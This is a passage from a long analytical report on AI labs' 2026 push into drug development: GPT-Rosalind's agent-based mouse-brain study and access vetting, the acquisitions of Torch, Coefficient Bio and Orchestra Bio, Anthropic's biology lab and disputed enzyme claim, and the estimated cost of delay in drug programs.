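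The data came from an atlas of the mouse brain that PerturbAI had released in March. Scientists used CRISPR, a gene-editing method, to disrupt 1,947 genes linked to disease. They measured gene activity in the nuclei of individual cells, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). Comparing cells with and without a disruption shows which other genes respond to it. The atlas covers about 7.7 million cells, so the hard part is interpreting it. For each disrupted gene, someone has to review the responses, search the literature for an explanation and decide whether the result deserves another experiment.

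The researchers divided this work among 1,946 GPT-Rosalind agents. Some analyzed how cells responded and others searched for papers. The system then joined their findings into a map connecting genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible mechanisms. The whole run took 32 minutes.

In their preprint, the researchers estimate that one person working through the disruptions and papers in turn would need between several months and a year. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) notes that they calculated this from assumed reading times rather than timing anyone. The estimate is plausible, since at one hour per gene, 1,947 genes would take a person 49 forty-hour weeks. But it compares many agents with one person. If all the agents worked for the full 32 minutes, they used about 1,040 hours between them, and a single agent running continuously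 would have needed around six weeks. Most of the speed therefore comes from dividing the work, which a laboratory could also do with people if it could afford enough.

The researchers also checked whether dividing the work improved the results. Experts compared 20 pairs of reports, one from the large system and one from a single agent, without knowing which was which. They judged the reports on novelty, supporting evidence and whether the idea deserved follow-up. In 60 judgments, they preferred the large system 45 times and the single agent 10 times, with 5 ties. On the largest task, the large system cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11.

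This is decent evidence that many agents write better reports than a single agent. The experts did not compare the reports with a human specialist's, and they judged how promising the explanations looked without knowing whether they were true.

One of the leads concerns Dctn1, a gene for part of the machinery that moves material around inside cells. When the researchers disrupted it, genes that help make cholesterol became more active. They suggest that problems with moving cholesterol might contribute to the loss of nerve cells in some diseases, but nobody has tested the idea yet. PerturbAI and OpenAI next plan to look for drug targets together, using PerturbAI's data from living animals.

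### Trusted access

OpenAI gives GPT-Rosalind only to organizations it has vetted, a scheme it calls trusted access. It restricts access because knowledge useful for making medicines can also help someone make a biological weapon. For example, a vaccine researcher and an attacker might both need to know why a virus failed to grow in the laboratory. Before the April launch, more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that companies use to train AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

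General models deal with this problem partly by refusing questions that look alarming, which frustrates biologists who may have legitimate reasons to ask them. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions and made vetting customers its main safeguard. The model still refuses requests that would clearly help someone build a weapon. OpenAI rated the model's biological and chemical capability as "High" on its internal risk scale, one level below "Critical", and gave GPT-5.5 the same rating.

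An applicant has to show that it does legitimate research with a public benefit, has rules against misuse and can keep the model secure. OpenAI also checks that the business is real. An approved customer must limit access to staff who need it and guard against misuse by its own employees. OpenAI watches for suspicious use and can withdraw access, but for the June model it chose not to run the automated monitors that block unsafe answers as the model writes them. It might learn of deliberate harm by a customer's employee only afterwards, so the arrangement depends heavily on choosing the right customers.

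OpenAI has since divided access into two tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, and offers a version of the June model with stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes GPT-Rosalind-6. Each tier requires separate approval.

This leaves out many people with good reasons to use the model. The Academic Plan is open only to laboratories at US universities, and approval of one laboratory does not cover other departments. University groups elsewhere need an enterprise or business agreement with OpenAI, and independent researchers have no obvious way to get access.

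How much researchers without access to the model lose depends on their work. Anyone can use the plugins, and Jiao told Buntz that the workflows "will run well with GPT-5.5", so a scientist who mostly analyzes sequencing data may hardly notice the model's absence. A virologist whose ordinary questions trigger refusals is worse off. A small institute abroad may also have more trouble proving its good intentions than a large drug company with a compliance department. Restricting access also harms science, because researchers without it can't independently check what OpenAI reports about the model.

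The rules also bar approved customers from using the API in products they sell to others, though they may use it for internal tools. An independent Orchestra therefore could not have built GPT-Rosalind into the software it offered to biotechs. OpenAI can change the rules or make an exception for any vendor, so this restriction alone hardly explains the acquisition, but it does show one practical advantage of being part of OpenAI.

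### What drug companies do with it

The early customers OpenAI named in April were the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory equipment company Thermo Fisher Scientific, and the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organization. The consulting firms McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain help customers find uses for the model and connect it to their systems.

Little is public about how these companies use it. Stéphane Bancel, Moderna's chief executive, said the model could already combine complex data and turn the findings into plans for experiments, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a site whose articles are written by AI. For Amgen, the launch announcement mentions only a general effort to speed up research and discovery.

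Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, joined in June. OpenAI says Novo's researchers use its models to analyze complex datasets, find patterns and test hypotheses faster. It expects GPT-Rosalind to help them connect evidence from papers, gene activity, protein structures and experiments. Mishal Patel, who leads AI for research and development at Novo, was more cautious and welcomed "the opportunity to explore" what the model could do, which suggests Novo was still evaluating it.

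All of these statements come from OpenAI or from customers helping to promote a launch. None includes a figure for time saved or the name of a drug candidate that the model helped find. That is not surprising after a few months, because drug companies rarely discuss early research, and a good target chosen in April would still be years from a clinical trial.

### After a promising result

Everything these customers describe happens near the start of a drug program. On its help page, OpenAI recommends GPT-Rosalind for bioinformaticians, computational biologists and biologists in early discovery, and considers it most valuable for understanding targets and generating hypotheses. The workflows on the product page cover sequencing data, targets, proteins, molecules and experiment planning, but no later stages of drug development.

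The KRAS demonstration stops at the same point, with a list of follow-up options. Suppose the scientist chooses to have a CRO test how tumors become resistant to a new compound. Somebody has to get a quote, sign a contract, ship the compound and find out when the results will arrive. If the results are good, the company needs a larger batch, a toxicity study and eventually an IND, each with its own supplier and delivery date. GPT-Rosalind could help design the resistance experiment and interpret its results, but the suite had no shared plan in which a late delivery would change the date of the next study.

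A customer could have built something similar with Codex, which can work with a company's internal files, by having an engineer connect it to a project plan and an accounting system. But OpenAI warns on its help page that using internal data is "not fully available out of the box" and may take custom setup. A large drug company has engineers who can do that work, but a biotech with 15 employees probably doesn't, and would have had to keep its program plan in a spreadsheet or buy software such as Orchestra's.

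## Life sciences acquisitions by AI labs in 2026

Orchestra was at least the third health or life sciences startup that a leading AI lab bought in 2026. In January, OpenAI bought Torch, which made an app for personal medical records. In April, OpenAI's rival Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a drug research startup. All three startups were small, and neither buyer announced a price.

### Torch, January

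OpenAI announced its purchase of Torch in an X post on January 12. Torch was founded in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI buys Torch to bring unified medical data into ChatGPT Health* (2026). Its app put a person's lab results, prescriptions, diagnoses, past treatments, and recordings or summaries of doctor visits into one view, and used AI to summarize them and look for patterns over time. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI acquires healthcare startup Torch to build out ChatGPT Health* adds that the app was a year old and names four people who moved to OpenAI: Ilya Abyzov, Eugene Huang, James Hamlin and Ryan Oman. They may have been most or all of the company.

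Reports differ on how much OpenAI paid for Torch. The Information reported about $100 million, which TechInformed's *OpenAI buys health data startup Torch* describes as equity, while CNBC reported roughly $60 million. According to BenefitsPRO's *OpenAI acquires health tech startup as it continues push into health care* (2026), CNBC's figure came from one person familiar with the deal, who stayed anonymous because the details were confidential. One of the reports may be wrong. Both could be right if the higher figure includes shares that Torch's staff would get only by staying at OpenAI for some years. This explanation is a guess, though such arrangements are common when a large company buys a small team.

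OpenAI wanted Torch for ChatGPT Health, which it had previewed the week before. ChatGPT Health lets people connect their medical records and wellness apps to the chatbot. OpenAI said that one in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users asked about health every week, but the chatbot had no access to most of these users' records. A model given one blood test can explain the result, but it needs several years of tests to identify a trend, and different laboratories may use different names and units for the same measurement. Torch, a young company, had focused on reconciling these differences. It is unclear how much of Torch's software ended up in ChatGPT Health.

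OpenAI probably did not buy Torch for training data. TechInformed notes that OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations in ChatGPT Health. The Torch app was also a year old, so it is unlikely to have held many records.

Like Orchestra's product, Torch's gathered scattered records into one place where a language model could use them. Torch's product handled a patient's records rather than those of a drug program, and the company had nothing to do with developing drugs.

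### Coefficient Bio, April

The Information's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* first reported the Coefficient deal on April 2, citing one person with knowledge of it. Newcomer (2026) provided better evidence for the price the next day in *Anthropic Buys Stealth Dimension-Backed Coefficient Bio in $400M+ Stock Deal*, after obtaining a letter to investors from Dimension, a venture capital firm that owned half of the startup. Dimension told its investors that the price was just over $400 million in Anthropic stock. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic moves deeper into biotech with reported Coefficient Bio deal*, TechCrunch's sources confirmed that the deal had closed but would not discuss the amount. Anthropic declined to comment to Newcomer.

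Coefficient was about eight months old. It had fewer than ten employees according to The Information's source, six according to the PitchBook figure cited in Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*, and eight according to *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026). Anthropic therefore paid about $44 million to $67 million per employee. If the four people named at Torch were its whole staff, OpenAI paid $15 million to $25 million per employee.

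Dimension also boasted of a 38,513% internal rate of return, the yearly growth rate that would turn what it invested into what it received. That rate multiplies money by 386 in a year, or by about 53 in eight months. If Dimension invested everything at the start, it put in roughly $4 million to receive $200 million, half of the $400 million. The real sum could be quite different if the money went in later or in stages. Either way, Coefficient probably lacked the money for large experiments, and Anthropic was paying mostly for what eight or so people knew and might build.

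The price looks less extravagant relative to Anthropic's valuation. *Anthropic buoys biotech ambitions with $400 million acquisition* compares it with the $380 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic in February. At that valuation, Anthropic gave up about 0.1% of its equity and no cash.

Accounts differ on what Coefficient was making. The Information describes a platform where AI would plan drug research, manage regulatory strategy for clinical trials and find opportunities for new drugs. Newcomer describes AI models for biological research and an ambition to build superintelligence for science. Buntz also lists choosing targets and designing molecules. Samuel Stanton, a co-founder, wrote in a January recruiting post that the startup would change how the drug industry "learns and makes decisions." These descriptions are compatible, but eight people can't have finished all of it in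 eight months, and the public never saw a product.

Orchestra Bio's founders had some experience in both the science and the business of drug development. Nathan Frey, the chief technology officer, had led a group at Prescient Design, the part of the drug maker Genentech that uses machine learning to design biological molecules. Aris Theologis, the chief executive, had been chief business officer at Evozyne, where he set up a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia. Joyce Hong, a third co-founder, came from the drug company Roivant Sciences.

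Coefficient Bio's team joined Anthropic's healthcare and life sciences group under Eric Kauderer-Abrams. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* noted at the time that The Information's source did not explain what Coefficient would add to the group. Anthropic has since launched a research product and opened a biology laboratory, but it is unclear whether Coefficient's team contributed to either.

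Anthropic also bought companies outside biology. Coefficient was its third purchase in six months, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), after Vercept, which automated computer tasks, and the developer of Bun, a tool for programmers. OpenAI's purchase of a talk show was in the news the same week.

### Three different products

| | Torch | Coefficient Bio | Orchestra Bio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
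| News of the deal | January 12 | April 2 | October 20 |
| Age | 1 to 2 years | about 8 months | 4 years |
| Staff | at least 4 | 6 to 9 | about 20 |
| Product | App that combines a person's medical records | Unreleased platform for planning drug research and designing molecules | Agents that track and coordinate drug programs |
| Reported price | $60 million or $100 million | just over $400 million, in stock | undisclosed |
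| Destination | ChatGPT Health | Healthcare and life sciences group | Rosalind |

Coefficient, the youngest of the three startups, had no product on the market but sold for the highest known price. This makes it hard to estimate what OpenAI paid for Orchestra. Coefficient had probably raised much less than Orchestra's roughly $20 million, yet it sold for twenty times that figure, so Orchestra's funding doesn't indicate its price.

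Coefficient and Orchestra worked on different parts of planning, so they were not competitors. If a biotech had two candidate drugs and enough money for one, software of the kind Coefficient was building would help it choose between them and decide which trial would satisfy the FDA. Orchestra's agents would then track whether the toxicity report and the trial batch were on time.

Better choices could be worth far more than better tracking. If they raised the phase 2 success rate from 28% to 35%, for example, the same number of candidates would yield a quarter more medicines, which no scheduling tool can achieve. But the company might wait years to learn whether it chose well, since phase 2 alone takes about three years, and even then a single success or failure proves little about the software. Orchestra's product is less ambitious, but a customer can find out much sooner whether it works,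 because an agent that puts the wrong date in a plan causes trouble within weeks.

### Building: Claude Science and the laboratory

Anthropic has developed more of its life sciences business in-house than through acquisitions. It launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025 and Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. On June 30, 2026, it released Claude Science, a research workbench with more than 60 scientific databases and connectors. According to Buntz, a coordinating agent assigns parts of a task to specialist agents, and a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations before the scientist sees the result. The software runs on the laboratory's own computers, where large datasets remain, and sends Claude only the context it needs for each step.

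Claude Science does much the same work as Rosalind Workbench but uses a different model. Anthropic used its existing general models instead of training a specialized one, and opened the beta to paying subscribers, including individuals. Using general models looks reasonable now that they have probably passed some of GPT-Rosalind's June scores.

Anthropic's claims about the product also quickly became more ambitious. In January Kauderer-Abrams advised customers not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal with the FDA without them. At the June launch Zubair Jandali, who runs sales and partnerships for the same business, said Claude could "run the work" of life sciences research and development. Jandali was promoting the product, and a workbench that analyzes data is still far from running a drug program. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since a person can supervise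 an agent that does most of the work, but customers could easily draw different conclusions from them.

At the same event, Anthropic announced its own drug discovery program for neglected diseases, which ordinary drug companies have little commercial reason to pursue. Kauderer-Abrams did not say what would happen to a promising candidate. Developing it would make Anthropic a small sponsor that has to coordinate its own CROs and CDMO. Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent Alphabet founded in 2021, has gone further in this direction because its whole business is designing drugs.

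Anthropic went a step further by setting up its own laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. It formed its biology research group in the spring of 2026 and did not disclose the laboratory until September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's published conditions, under which human scientists do all the laboratory work and do not handle pathogens that can infect people. Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that developing a new way of doing research required its own laboratory and a single team responsible for both training Claude in biology and running experiments. The team can quickly test Claude's ideas and use the results to improve the next model. An AI lab that buys software or analyzes a partner's data has less control over which experiment comes next.

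In-house work may also make acquired expertise less valuable to a lab. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Designing biological molecules was Frey's specialty at Genentech. If a general model can do this at an expert's level, a team like Coefficient's is worth more for deciding which molecules to make and judging the results than for design.

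### The disputed enzyme system

On September 23, Anthropic announced the laboratory's first result. Around 950 Claude agents had searched large DNA databases and found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA (Reuters, *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*, 2026). Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART, because the enzyme is associated with a row of repeated DNA sequences, a layout that resembles CRISPR.

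Biologists have good reason to look for such oddities. They first noticed CRISPR as a strange repeat in bacterial DNA, and it later became the basis of gene editing. An enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring made possible PCR, the method laboratories use to copy DNA. But Anthropic does not know what ART does, and so far its only known resemblance to CRISPR is in layout. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, still considers the work a major advance because the agents did it mostly on their own.

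Other scientists thought the claims were overblown, according to a Bloomberg report that Mills cites. A scientist at the University of Copenhagen objected that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years, which raises the question of who found them first. He also said the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched its work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Two weeks after the announcement, Hunt (2026) was still reporting on the argument in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

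The second complaint is more serious for Anthropic. The company said in its announcement that Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists," which could be true even if Claude had learned where to look from the Copenhagen team. A language model does not normally carry what one user types into another user's session, so the team's work could probably have reached the agents only if Anthropic had trained a model on those conversations or on something else the team had written. Anthropic's training records and the dates of the conversations should show whether this happened. The overlap alone does not, because two groups that search the same public databases for unusual enzymes may well find the same ones.

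If the agents did find ART independently, the Copenhagen work supports part of Anthropic's case, because it suggests that the system is real and that specialists thought it worth several years of study. Claude would then have matched expert judgment about where to look, which is impressive, but Anthropic could not claim to be the first to notice it.

The finding is also far from producing a medicine. Even if ART proves to be a useful laboratory tool, researchers would have to learn what it does, adapt it and make a therapy with it before the program had a schedule for software like Orchestra's to manage.

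### Partnering

Partnerships cost less than either route. OpenAI got a large biological dataset to test GPT-Rosalind on through its study with PerturbAI and Scripps Research, without buying the company that made the data. Novo Nordisk and Moderna can show OpenAI what large drug makers need from its models.

An acquisition is exclusive, at least for as long as the staff stay, but a partner can also work with a rival. Novo Nordisk signed up for Rosalind in June, and at the end of that month Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, its outgoing chief scientific adviser, appeared on stage at the Claude Science event with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Her appearance does not make Novo an Anthropic customer, but it does suggest that drug companies see little reason to commit to one lab while the models keep changing.

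A partnership would also have suited Orchestra's product less well than PerturbAI's data. OpenAI can analyze a dataset once and publish the result, but software that tracks a drug program has to work with a customer's files every day for years, so the customer needs one company to fix it when it breaks. OpenAI could have written its own version, since the scheduling calculations are long established and its models can read documents. But it would at first have lacked Orchestra's experience of how biotechs and their suppliers record their work, and might have needed a year or two of customer trials to gain it.

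### Why the labs are buying

Commentators have offered several explanations for these acquisitions. The most direct evidence supports the view that the labs expect life sciences to become a large business. Kauderer-Abrams told Fierce Biotech in January that healthcare and life sciences were among Anthropic's largest strategic bets. He wanted Claude to have skills "spanning everything from early-stage discovery through translation and commercialization." He said this about three months before the Coefficient deal, so he did not invent it to justify the deal, and a startup working on both molecular design and regulatory strategy fits what he described well. His remarks do not explain why Anthropic chose this startup or paid this price.

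Mills links the deals to the labs' need for revenue outside coding and cybersecurity. AI investors told Axios that as these companies go public, a key question is how far they can expand into new markets. Anthropic has since gone public, and CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* presents biology as part of the company's growth plan. Anthropic confirmed this ambition in its prospectus, writing that AI could "profoundly accelerate" progress in biology and medicine. However, commentators are inferring that these particular purchases were meant to impress investors. Torch and Coefficient were very small next to their buyers, and neither is known to have had much revenue.

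Direct evidence also supports access to customers as a motive, but for a program Anthropic built rather than a company it bought. According to Buntz, Anthropic presented its neglected-disease program partly as a way to gain credibility with the drug companies to which it sells Claude Science. It may have needed that credibility because in March the US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, had told its employees to stop using Claude, even though Elsa, the FDA's own AI tool for reviewing drugs, was based on it. Coefficient had no product, so it could not have brought many customers, although its founders had useful contacts. Orchestra had a product and dozens of design partners, so customers are a more plausible motive for that acquisition. But OpenAI already had Amgen, Moderna and Novo Nordisk as customers, and a few dozen small biotechs would add little to its sales.

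The scarcity of qualified staff is probably the best explanation for the $400 million Anthropic paid for Coefficient, which had eight people and an unfinished platform. Few people have both trained models for biology and worked on real drug programs, and Coefficient had itself been trying to recruit more of them in January. All three acquired teams joined their buyers. Anthropic has not explained the price, so this remains an inference. The explanation fits Orchestra less well, because OpenAI has plenty of engineers who can build planning software, and Orchestra had more than twice as many staff as Coefficient.

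Mills's own explanation is that AI companies want scientific prestige, so that they can say they cured cancer or solved mathematics, as well as made people more productive. Anthropic's laboratory is the best support for this view, because the company describes the laboratory's focus as fundamental biology, and an enzyme of unknown function brings in no money. But the laboratory also trains and tests Claude, so prestige may not be the main reason for it. Prestige can also hurt sales, because a drug company may hesitate to share its unpublished work after hearing a scientist suggest that Claude learned from his team's.

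Orchestra is the least glamorous of the three purchases, and prestige explains it least well, since the work involves tasks like noticing that a CDMO's email has gone unread for a week. OpenAI probably bought it for the reason given in its announcement, to help scientists manage the work that turns a discovery into a treatment. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to do this, because customers pay for its models by use. A drug program needs someone to check its schedule every day for a decade, while a scientist may need help choosing a target only a few times a year.

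## What OpenAI announced on October 20, 2026

OpenAI announced the purchase on its website and gave the story to Axios as an exclusive. The deal was already complete. OpenAI wrote that it "has acquired" Orchestra, although the summary it supplies to search engines has "is acquiring", probably left over from an earlier draft. Orchestra's technology and "team" are to join Rosalind. "Team" could mean all of Orchestra's staff or only those who accepted jobs at OpenAI.

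OpenAI wants to help scientists make discoveries and also manage the work of turning them into treatments, so that patients get treatments sooner. Rosalind already helped with discovery, and OpenAI bought Orchestra to manage the work that follows. Mills says both companies want agents that connect scientific findings with the decisions and next steps a potential treatment needs.

OpenAI did not disclose what it paid or set a release date for the planned tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio to Develop AI Tools for Drug Programs* (2026). Mills reports that OpenAI hopes AI can shorten drug development but gives no figure for how much, so even a small reduction would meet that goal.

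### What happens to existing customers

Mills doesn't mention Orchestra's existing customers or say whether the product will still be sold separately. A biotech in the middle of a drug program needs to know whether its planning software will still work next year.

The position of Orchestra Bio's customers depends partly on how OpenAI structured the purchase. When a buyer takes over a whole company, existing contracts usually continue on the same terms, but a buyer that takes only the software and staff can leave the contracts behind. OpenAI's wording suggests that it took over the whole company, so paying customers are probably safe until their contracts end. Design partners trying the product informally may have no such protection.

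OpenAI has treated customers very differently from one acquisition to the next. After it bought the database company Rockset in June 2024, customers had about three months to move elsewhere. When it bought Statsig, which makes software for testing product changes, in 2025, it said Statsig would keep operating independently and serving its customers. Orchestra looks more like Rockset, because OpenAI wants its technology inside another product. But Rosalind had no planning tool for customers to move to, which is a good reason to keep Orchestra's running for a while.

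Customers may also have to pass OpenAI's vetting, since only organizations with trusted access could use the new agents if they run on GPT-Rosalind. Vetting would be excessive for software that mostly reads invoices and delivery dates, which are of little use to someone building a weapon. OpenAI could avoid this by running the agents on a general model, as it already allows in Rosalind Workbench, and using GPT-Rosalind only for the biology.

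Suppliers make this harder because they work from the biotech's plan but may not have OpenAI's approval. If the plan contained GPT-Rosalind's analyses, the biotech might have to withhold them from an unapproved CRO, even if the CRO needed them to run the experiment properly.

Customers can't rely on OpenAI's promises about access when planning far ahead, either. On September 11, OpenAI wrote that all eligible organizations would continue to get the latest Rosalind models as it released them. Seven weeks later, it released GPT-Rosalind-6 only to a limited set of approved organizations. OpenAI decides who is eligible, so it didn't strictly break its promise, but a small biotech could reasonably have expected broader access.

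### From an analysis to a decision

A hypothetical antibody program shows what the combined product might do. OpenAI has announced only the general aim, so the steps and figures are invented.

A small biotech has an antibody, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, and wants to test its toxicity in animals. It has booked a rat study because a similar antibody worked in rats. The antibody must attach to the rat version of the target, or the study can't show whether blocking the target is harmful.

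A scientist asks GPT-Rosalind to compare the target in humans, rats and monkeys. It finds that the rat protein differs where the antibody attaches, and estimates a 30% chance that the antibody won't work in rats. It proposes a laboratory test of how strongly the antibody attaches to each version.

GPT-Rosalind could already do this much. In April, OpenAI said it had tested the model on protein structure and interactions, interpreting experimental results, and designing follow-up experiments. A specialist should still check the proposal before the company pays for it, because the June model failed most of the long analyses in GeneBench.

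The next step is to turn the proposal into tasks. The company needs a quote from a CRO, a signed contract and a shipment of the antibody, which together take two weeks. The laboratory work takes another four weeks and the report takes one, so the result arrives in week 7. Orchestra's agents could track these tasks once they were in the plan, but creating them automatically from GPT-Rosalind's proposal is part of the planned integration.

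For a single experiment, that link would save a project manager perhaps half an hour of copying tasks into the plan. The link becomes more useful if it also includes the reason for the experiment and the result that would change the plan. For example, the scientist might decide in advance to switch species if the antibody attaches to the rat protein less than a tenth as strongly as to the human one. When the report arrives, an agent could compare the measurement with that limit and alert the program leader. Without the limit, the agent could record only that the report had arrived.

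The program leader has to decide before then, because the rat study starts in week 5. It takes 26 weeks, including the report, so it would finish in week 31. If the company gives up the slot, the next opening for either species is in week 13, and the study would finish in week 39. If the company starts the rat study and then learns in week 7 that the antibody doesn't work in rats, it has to start over with monkeys in week 13. It would then also finish in week 39, but would have wasted $200,000 and the rats.

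At a 30% risk, starting on time gives an average finish of

0.7 × 31 + 0.3 × 39 = 33.4 weeks.

This is 5.6 weeks sooner than waiting, and the average loss is $60,000 (30% of $200,000). The company would pay about $10,700 for each week saved, which many sponsors would consider cheap.

But the trial also needs a batch of the drug. If the CDMO will finish and release the batch in week 30, the toxicity study will hold up the trial, so the weeks saved by starting it early are worth having. If the batch won't be ready until week 40, the study will finish first even without an early start, so the program leader should wait rather than risk $200,000 for no gain.

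This is a strong argument for joining the two products, because the program leader needs both the biological risk and the date the batch will be ready. GPT-Rosalind can estimate the risk but doesn't have the date, which Orchestra's agents can find in the plan. Without GPT-Rosalind, a person would have to supply the risk to those agents.

| Step | Who or what does it | Status at the time of the deal |
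|---|---|---|
| Compare the target across species | GPT-Rosalind | Existing |
| Propose the laboratory test | GPT-Rosalind | Existing |
| Turn the proposal into a task list | Orchestra's agents, from GPT-Rosalind's output | Planned |
| Track the tasks | Orchestra's agents | Existing, in a separate product |
| Compare starting with waiting | Orchestra's agents, with GPT-Rosalind's estimate of the risk | Agents could compare options; the link to GPT-Rosalind is planned |
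| Decide whether to start | Program leader | Human decision |
| Interpret the test result and revise the plan | GPT-Rosalind, then Orchestra's agents | Planned as a connected process |

The connection could also carry a wrong risk estimate into the schedule. Suppose the true risk is 60% because the model's estimate of how much the difference in the rat protein matters was wrong. Starting on time would then save only 3.2 weeks on average, at an average loss of $120,000, or $37,500 for each week saved. The schedule would look just as precise, so a program leader who saw only the two finish dates would have no reason to question it. The display should therefore show the 30% and its source next to the dates.

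OpenAI could build a simple version fairly quickly. Scientists can already use Codex to connect their tools, data and evidence in workflows that OpenAI says a team can review, share and reuse. A plugin for Orchestra could let GPT-Rosalind read dates from the plan and suggest new tasks. It would be more work to keep findings, experiments and tasks linked in one record, so that a corrected analysis changes every task that depends on it. Someone would also have to decide which changes need approval, because a revised analysis could otherwise automatically cancel a booking with a CDMO.

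### Reactions from the industry and investors

The early coverage is a poor guide to what drug developers think of the deal. Mills quotes no drug company, customer or outside specialist, and treats the purchase as part of a wider shift in the AI race from building the best models to applying them across industries. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI acquires Orchestra Bio to advance AI drug development*, presents it as an expansion of OpenAI's work in drug development. Both views are reasonable, but neither helps a biotech decide whether to trust the software with its schedule. Project managers who used Orchestra on a real program could judge that much better.

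Praise from Orchestra's investors is weak evidence, because 8VC, Andreessen Horowitz and the other backers are entitled to a share of whatever OpenAI paid. They may not all have made a profit. Venture investors usually have the right to get their money back before founders and staff receive anything for their shares. If Orchestra's investors had that right on the full $20 million or so that the company raised, a price of $15 million would have lost them about a quarter of their money and left the founders with nothing for their shares. At $100 million, everyone would have done well. Without knowing the price, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI bought a thriving company or rescued a struggling one.

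Andreessen Horowitz also reportedly holds shares in OpenAI, so it had an interest on both sides of the deal, though probably not an equal one. If it owned 15% of Orchestra and 0.5% of OpenAI, for example, each extra $10 million in the price would bring it $1.5 million as a seller and cost it $50,000 as a part-owner of the buyer. With stakes anything like these, it would want a high price. The overlap is another reason to discount the firm's opinion of the combination, though it doesn't show that the firm arranged the deal or that OpenAI overpaid.

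### Since the announcement

OpenAI's main life sciences releases over the next five weeks, from the mouse-brain study to the protein-design results, concerned research, and none was a tool for managing a drug program. One was GPT-Rosalind-6, but OpenAI had probably finished most of the work on that model before Orchestra's staff could contribute.

Five weeks is too short to judge the integration. Rosalind Workbench, the obvious place for a shared plan, is still in research preview. Orchestra's engineers also have to adapt their software to OpenAI's systems and, if the old product is still running, support its users. A team of about 20 may find it hard to do both quickly.

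## Can agents shorten drug development?

The best argument for agents like Orchestra's is that drug programs spend a lot of time waiting, delay is expensive, and faster research gives project managers more to keep track of. Some evidence supports each point. But no public controlled trial has tested an agent managing a drug program, so any estimate of the time agents could save depends heavily on assumptions.

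### What a day of delay costs

Conference speakers and salespeople have long told drug companies that a day of delay costs $4 million in lost sales. *How Much Does a Day of Delay in a Clinical Trial Really Cost?* (Getz, 2024) traces that figure to two estimates from 1993, which divided a typical blockbuster drug's expected annual sales by 365. Getz runs the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which has since produced a better estimate.

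The Tufts team took 645 drugs launched since 2000 and divided each drug's total sales by its days on the market. The average was about $500,000 a day, an eighth of the old figure. Daily sales varied widely by field, with a median of $1.4 million for cardiovascular drugs and $840,000 for cancer drugs.

Getz adds that the average has been falling by more than $80,000 a year as companies launch drugs for smaller groups of patients. At that rate it would reach zero in about six years, so the decline has to slow. Some of the decline may also come from the method, because sales usually take several years to build up and recent launches have had less time.

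Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2025) give a higher figure, $800,000 a day, in *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development*, a white paper that also covers 645 drugs. They don't explain the difference, but they left out drugs with no 2022 sales data. Getz's article doesn't mention this exclusion, which would raise the average if it removed drugs that no longer sell. The calculations below use the more cautious figure, $500,000.

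Trials also cost money while they run. The Tufts team divided the budgets of more than 400 trials by their length and got $55,716 a day in phase 3, $23,737 in phase 2 and $7,829 in phase 1. An idle day probably costs less, because a sponsor pays for most scans and clinic visits per patient, however long enrollment takes. But the figures leave out the sponsor's own staff, who are paid even while they wait for a contract.

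A broader estimate by Graham Wylie of the Medical Research Network put the cost at $112,000 a day, according to *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*. Wylie started from the $200 million to $400 million that a company with a single product spends over about seven years. His figure matches $200 million divided by the number of working days in that period. Dividing by calendar days would give about $78,000.

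The sales figures are for drugs that reached the market, but a sponsor deciding whether to pay for faster work doesn't know if its drug will. The next table therefore multiplies $500,000 by the chance of approval at the start of each phase, using Citeline's success rates.

| Start of | Chance of approval | Expected sales lost per day | Direct trial cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 6.7% | $33,500 | $7,829 |
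| Phase 2 | 14.2% | $71,000 | $23,737 |
| Phase 3 | 50.6% | $253,000 | $55,716 |

Kleiner Perkins claims that every week of delay costs drug developers millions in lost revenue. That is about right for a drug that wins approval, which loses $3.5 million a week. For a drug entering phase 1, the expected loss is nearer $235,000 a week, and that is revenue rather than profit, about a decade away. Delay is still expensive, but an agent that prevents it is worth far more to a company with a drug in phase 3 than to the small, early-stage biotechs that Orchestra seems to have mostly courted.

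### More ideas than laboratories can test

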